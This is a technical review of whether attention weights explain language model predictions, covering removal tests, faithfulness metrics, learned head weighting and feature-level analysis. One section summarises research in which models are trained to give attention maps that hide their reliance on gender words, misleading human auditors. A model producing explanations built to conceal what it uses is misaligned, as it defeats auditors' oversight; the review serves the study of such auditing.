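Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing. They also confirmed that trained models with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and said that anyone looking for the one true explanation in an attention map should therefore be cautious. Jain and Wallace accepted that a model might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found, and that an output may have several plausible explanations.

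### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that did not occur in training.

The first test removed one attention weight at a time from models that attend to whole sentences. The models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the rating in a review, and most of the texts had ten sentences or fewer. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it still left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in each of the four datasets.

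An unchanged decision does not prove that the sentence was unimportant. If three sentences in a question each mention football, the model can lose any one of them and still choose "sports". Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights cumulatively, from the highest down, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which this time measured how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision.

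In every model that mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking led to a changed decision first on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Attention still usually beat a random order. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Their test was easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's because it measured only which states mattered to the attention layer, not which words mattered to the model.

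### Maps that hide what a model uses

Developers can also train a model to produce misleading attention maps. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) showed that a model can give very little attention to certain words while still relying on them. In one task, models had to distinguish physicians from surgeons by their biographies, and gender was a strong clue in the data. Models trained this way kept an accuracy of about 96%, while models without access to the gender words reached only 93% to 95%.

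Three graduate students then judged from these models' attention maps whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of predictions with ordinary maps and for none with altered maps. Nobody knows the correct percentage, but zero is almost certainly too low for a model whose accuracy depends on gender words. The students also rated the altered maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

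Pruthi and colleagues found that information about a word could reach the classifier through the states of neighbouring words. An auditor therefore can't accept a low attention weight as proof that a model ignores a word, particularly if the developer knew that someone would inspect the weights. The study doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive maps.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

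Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights that give the same output. Finding such weights counts against attention as an explanation only if two different maps cannot both explain the same output. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on what someone uses the map to claim.

Changing the weights without changing the output refutes the claim that the review scored 0.01 because the model put its weight on *waste* rather than on other positions. This is true even if the model would never produce the new weights itself. The random shuffles are better evidence against the claim than the search, because nobody selected them for preserving the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out how much freedom 179 weights allow, which explains why a search succeeds but not why a typical shuffle changes the output so little.

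Another possible claim is that the word *waste* helped to produce the low score. A researcher cannot refute this by substituting new attention weights. Jain and Wallace write that *waste* and *was* cannot both be responsible, but the state at *was* may be negative because the BiLSTM had already read *waste* in the backward direction. Testing the claim requires removing *waste* from the text.

The argument from rival models rests on a different premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, finding two models with the same predictions but different attention maps would prove that the maps are unfaithful. But networks can compute the same function in different ways, and then each map may accurately describe its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models are therefore weak evidence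 against using attention to explain one particular model, but stronger evidence against using a map to show how the task has to be solved.

### Whether gradients are a fair standard

The correlation test assumes that gradients and leave-one-out effects approximate true importance. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat either measure as ground truth, but argue that if attention consistently disagrees with both, anyone who relies on attention should be worried. The correlation between the two measures was also higher than attention's correlation with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

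Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the comparison with newer methods. One was LIME, which masks random parts of a text many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Others calculate each word's contribution from gradients along a path between an empty text and the real one. They tested a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for which they used attention rollout. The average τ was:

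| | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| the other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods than they agreed with one another, as Jain and Wallace had found. In DistilBERT, the other methods agreed with one another even less than they agreed with attention, so low agreement there is not evidence against attention in particular. The methods also define importance differently. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing it, and a model may respond quite differently to the two.

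Another problem is that Kendall's τ gives the order of two unimportant words as much influence as the order of two important ones. Suppose two methods both give one word in a 20-word sentence by far the highest score and rank the other 19 in unrelated orders. They agree on all 19 pairs that contain the top word and on about half of the remaining 171, so τ is only 19/190 = 0.10. To avoid this problem, *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves. In this example it would be close to 1.

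Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. Changing the measure may not be enough, since Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results with Pearson and Spearman correlations in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They advise against judging attention by rank correlation and suggest asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition. This would replace a doubtful test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility.

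Checking agreement with gradients is thus useful as a warning sign in small recurrent models, where the other measures are fairly consistent, but it cannot show whether a map is faithful. Removing words from the input tests this more directly, because the map can be used to predict the effect.

### A procedure for testing a map

A researcher who wants to know whether a map identifies the words behind an output can proceed as follows:

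1. Fix the output to be explained and the rule for drawing the map before looking at any results. The output should be the model's actual answer, even if it is wrong. In a transformer, leave attention sinks out of the ranking.
2. If the model is small enough to retrain, train a version with uniform attention weights. If it performs as well as the original, the task is a poor test of attention.
3. Remove the words with the highest weights and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. Do the same for the words with the lowest weights and for several random sets of the same size.
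4. Keep only the highest-weighted words, remove everything else, and record the probability again.
5. Repeat with different numbers of words and over many texts.

Steps 3 and 4 give two standard scores:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the chosen words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(chosen words alone)

A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 and the researcher selects a fifth of the words in three ways:

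| Words selected | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest weights | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| random | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| lowest weights | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These invented results would support the attention map as an explanation of the output. If removing random words had also lowered the probability to 0.40, the drop would show only that the model needs most of its text.

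*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) also uses a tougher baseline, a random search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. With a limit of about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. An attention map takes only one run, so it need not match the random search, but the gap between their scores shows how much better a selection of words could have scored.

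### The problem with removing words

Removing *waste* from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time", and keeping only a tenth of a review leaves a string of fragments. The model has probably never processed such text in training. Its output may change because the text is strange, even if the removed words carried little meaning.

In a single trained model, removing words certainly causes the change in output. But Hase and colleagues object that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned about the words. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing each word with a special mask token. Every importance score would depend on the model's output for the mask token, about which it had learned nothing.

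How words are removed therefore matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words by five methods and measured how much the models' accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced each word with the mask token or blocked all attention to it. Replacing the word's vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural text. Accuracy may be an unfair measure of that method, because the new words can support a different answer.

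A more thorough remedy is to train the models on incomplete texts as well. For each training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of its words removed and the correct answer unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also changed the test scores. On one question-answering dataset, the comprehensiveness that random search could reach fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, so much of the original score may have reflected the model's reaction to damaged text. But an explanation of the retrained model's outputs may not hold for the original. When a model is already in use or too large to retrain, researchers have to remove words in the way that disrupts the text least and check their results with a second method.

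The random sets in step 3 only partly solve this problem. Removing them damages the text too, but losing *waste* and losing *the* may disrupt a sentence to different degrees. Comparing words of the same grammatical type would make the test fairer. Researchers should report how far removing the highest-weighted words lowers the probability compared with removing similar words at random, for what share of texts, and on which task, rather than a simple pass or fail.

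## What attention shows about current language models

Attention weights can be good evidence of which words affected a generative model's answer if researchers first identify which heads to rely on. A large model has hundreds of heads, and many attend to words that hardly affect what it writes.

### Learning which heads to rely on

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call part of a text influential if removing it makes the model less likely to write the same answer. They remove a token by masking it, which stops every head in every layer from attending to it. Measuring influence directly takes many runs of the model for each new answer, so their method, AT2, learns to predict the effect of masking from the attention weights:

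1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's answer.
2. For each example, make 32 random maskings, each of which hides about half of the source text. Record how probable a sentence from the original answer is under each masking.
3. Record how much attention each head gave to each token while the model was writing that sentence.
4. Give every head one coefficient, and adjust the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens predicts the recorded probabilities as well as possible.

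The score of a token s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the average attention that head h gave to s while the model wrote the sentence, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. All the coefficients start out equal, which amounts to plain averaging, and training then changes them. Suppose a model has two heads, whose coefficients end up as 5 and 0.2:

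| Passage | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Plain average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 3.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Plain averaging ranks C first because head 2 attends to it strongly. The learned scores rank A first because head 1 predicted the effects of masking better in training. Step 4 maximises a correlation, which ignores scale, so the scores predict which maskings will have larger effects but not how far the probability will fall.

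In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. It correctly answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it generated the second sentence, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Simply averaging attention across the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 picked out words about the field goals, and masking parts of the text 256 separate times gave similar results.

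Such an example shows only that the map is plausible. Masking tests on 400 new examples from each of several datasets provide better evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked the five highest-scoring parts of each text and measured how much less probable the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of masking parts at random. AT2 beat plain averaging and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and it did about as well as methods that need at least 32 new runs of the model for every answer. Plain averaging did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

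Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested, so the same heads seem to be informative across tasks.

Here, a token's influence means the effect of masking attention to it. The tests use the same kind of masking as the training. Masking a position also hides any information from earlier words that the model has stored there, so a full stop might score highly even though it means little itself.

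Adding up separate scores also misses interactions. If a report states a distance twice, AT2 can predict the effect of masking both mentions by assigning half the effect to each, but it will then wrongly predict that masking only one has an effect. Another limit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, is that attention reflects all the words a model might write next. If the model gives *cat* a probability of 0.5 and *dog* 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although it will write only one.

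### Changing the attention directly

If a model's attention to certain words helps it to predict text, giving those words more attention might improve the predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words, which for them include articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They added a bonus of up to 2 to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest bonus, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% to 24%. The effects on how well the models used earlier text were mostly disappointing:

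| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2 | no significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2 | up to 5.0 points worse |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 5 | up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones |

The models are small and there were few runs, especially for LLaMA. Dangal and Shakya also checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't be sure that it occurred at 40 to 90 tokens, where they looked for many of the effects. The harm to the larger LLaMA may well be due to chance, since it appeared even with a bonus of 0.1, which can't raise a weight in a single head by more than about 11%.

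The measured shift is also surprisingly small. In a head that gives function words 30% of its attention, a bonus of 2 would raise their share to 76%. The overall rise was only 16% to 24%, so the bonus probably changed the weights much less than intended.

Even a stronger version of this experiment wouldn't contradict AT2. Dangal and Shakya tested whether a model does better when someone adds attention to words chosen in advance. AT2 uses the model's own attention weights to predict which words matter, and those weights could predict this accurately even if every change to them made the model worse.

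Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model recalls earlier text. They tested whether models could pick out the right name from four in a text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. But compared with attention at five tokens, attention had faded by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention faded less recalled more, as one would expect if fading attention limited recall. OPT's results across distances support their argument better, because its success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though its attention faded. However, changing the distance also changed how far apart the four names were.

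### Attention within written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes out becomes part of the input for its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore used AT2 to find which parts of this reasoning affected the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. They tested it on questions about passages of text and on opinion questions about global issues. AT2 again did better than gradients and plain averaging, and about as well as separate masking of each text. For an answer about the influence of the United Nations, plain averaging highlighted most of the reasoning, while AT2 highlighted only a few phrases, including one about peacekeeping missions.

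The test shows which thoughts the model drew on while writing the answer, but it can't show why the model reached its conclusion. In another example, about religious minorities, direct masking highlighted a closing thought that matched part of the answer almost word for word. This near-copying doesn't show where the thought came from, or whether the conclusion was already fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

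*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence further back, through the sentences the model has already written. Suppose a prompt reads "Ann has three bags of four apples. She eats two apples." The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The first calculation draws only on the sentence about the bags. The second draws 0.8 of its influence from the first calculation and 0.2 from the sentence about eating. A method that measures only direct influence from the prompt would assign no influence to the sentence about the bags. Walker and Ewetz multiply the influences along each path, which gives that sentence 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the sentence about eating 0.2.

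Their method can use influence scores from any source. They tested one version that multiplies attention weights by gradients and another that removes one sentence at a time. To compare the results, they removed sentences from the prompt in order of score and tracked the probability of the original output. The table gives the area under the resulting curve; lower is better.

| Task and model | Attention × gradients, direct | Traced through reasoning | Removal, direct | Traced through reasoning |
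|---|---|---|---|---|
| maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| maths, Qwen 3 8B | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| multi-step questions, Llama 3 8B | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| multi-step questions, Qwen 3 8B | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Tracing influence through the reasoning helped every time, but the attention-based scores stayed well behind the removal-based ones. The comparison favours removal because the test also works by removing sentences. The tracing also assumes that all influence is positive and that the influences on each sentence add up to 1, so a sentence that hardly depended on earlier ones would still pass a full share of credit back to them.

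Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that steer a model's reasoning. They used 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They averaged each head's attention between every two sentences to find "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences whatever the model is writing. These heads attended most to sentences that set out a plan, express doubt ("Wait...") or check a result, and little to calculations.

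To test whether these sentences mattered, the researchers had the model continue each solution 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20 bits, counting four for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Continuations from just after the thirteenth sentence, a proposal to convert the number to decimal, were much more likely to reach 19 than those from just before it.

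Across the 20 solutions, the attention a sentence received from receiver heads had an average correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in this test. Masking all attention to a sentence predicted the effects between pairs of sentences no better, with a correlation of 0.20, though this rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the test partly explains these low correlations. Bogdan and colleagues also used the cosine similarity of encoder embeddings to decide whether a rewritten sentence meant the same as the original, with a threshold of 0.8. Cosine similarity changes little when a quantity changes, so two sentences that give different results for a calculation could count as equivalent.

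They then removed receiver heads and compared the effect with that of removing other heads from the same layers:

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the difference at 512 heads is clear. It suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads for solving these problems, but it doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to most. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from these heads as in the version without reasoning training, but a Llama reasoning model showed no such difference.

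### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map doesn't show what information a head moves, why the head attends to a position or what later layers do with the result. Weighting the map by the lengths of the value vectors doesn't show these things either, because a vector's length doesn't indicate what the vector means.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses these gaps. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They first write each vector as a sum of features, which are directions that researchers can often label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". An attention score before the softmax is a dot product, so it splits into one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for whatever the features miss. A score of 4, for instance, might consist of 2.5 from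 a query feature for finding an aunt's name paired with a key feature for such a name, 1 from a general preference for names and 0.5 from everything else. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to passing a feature on to the next layer.

Researchers applied feature analysis to attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with *Sally*. An attention map can show that the model attended to the first *Sally*, and the feature analysis also shows that the attention heads selected for names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at *Sally*, the model stopped repeating the name and instead predicted common names for aunts.

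An attention map can hide differences that affect a model's answer. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to *banana* when the two match, and others do so when they clash, so a map averaged over both kinds of head could look much the same for the two questions. To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues left the word *yellow* in the text but replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads. The attention shifted from the first kind of head to the second, and the answer changed to no.

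The method explains only the scores of individual positions, while the weights also depend on competition among all the positions. In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers had to change 3% to 10% of all heads because other heads compensated when only a few stopped attending. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts, so it can't show how often such explanations succeed.

Even for a single attention head, the words at two positions may not show why the head connects them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast* to the word *a* in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from *a* to the name of a Zambian charity and stored information about Zambia at *a*. When the researchers replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the 0.87 weight fell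 to 0.08.

This head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices were applied, the average was −0.47. A large weight from this head can therefore be a sign that two places don't match, though someone who read attention as similarity would conclude that they do.

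A head can also do several unrelated things. Another head attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, from one line break to the previous one, and between the two tokens of years such as 1776. A label based on a few maps may describe only one of these patterns. Heads in the middle layers are even harder to label, and Luger and colleagues could only partly explain the one that responds to mismatched places.

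Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the small set of features that makes an attention head attend to a particular token. These features are written at one position and read from another.

### Attention in recent tests of attribution methods

Attribution methods score the parts of a text, or of a model, by their contribution to an output. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test for comparing these methods. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the vectors of the other words to zero, so methods with generally higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17, so random scores did better on sufficiency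 (0.132 against 0.052).

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.24, and taking their square roots (0.8, 0.2 and 0.2) raises the average to 0.4. The researchers repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. The table averages their results over five datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Higher is better in both columns, although lower is better under the standard definition of sufficiency.

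| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| attention in the last layer | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| setting value vectors to zero | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| random scores | 0.40 | 0.64 |

On sufficiency, attention beat random scores for every dataset and both models, and did about as well as gradients. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores in seven of the ten cases. Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, leads on comprehensiveness mainly because of one model's results on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the scores were unusually high. Without that dataset, raw attention would have averaged 0.57 for that model and Grad-ELLM 0.55.

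These results probably understate what attention can show, because the test used only the last layer and didn't include a method like AT2 that learns which heads to rely on. Setting word vectors to zero is also one of the more disruptive ways to remove words, as Hase and colleagues found.

Other methods trace an output to the model's internal components instead of the input words. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-offs. Researchers can replace each component's values with those from a different input, but this takes a separate run for every component. Gradients take less computation but can miss components that matter, and methods that learn which components to mask can be unstable. The paper's method learns a ranking of the components. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the top k components intact and replaces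 the others with values from a different input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer.

The method came first on a public benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how strongly the selected components favour the right answer over a wrong one, relative to the whole model. It would be about 1 if every selection matched the whole model exactly. At 5.6, the selections often favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does, perhaps because they leave out components that work against that answer. Arora and colleagues recognise that the score has no upper limit, and they also measure how often small selections still favour the original answer. Their method did well on that measure too.

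The method can rank attention heads, among other components. A high rank is evidence that a head matters to the answer, and the head's attention map can then show which positions it took information from.
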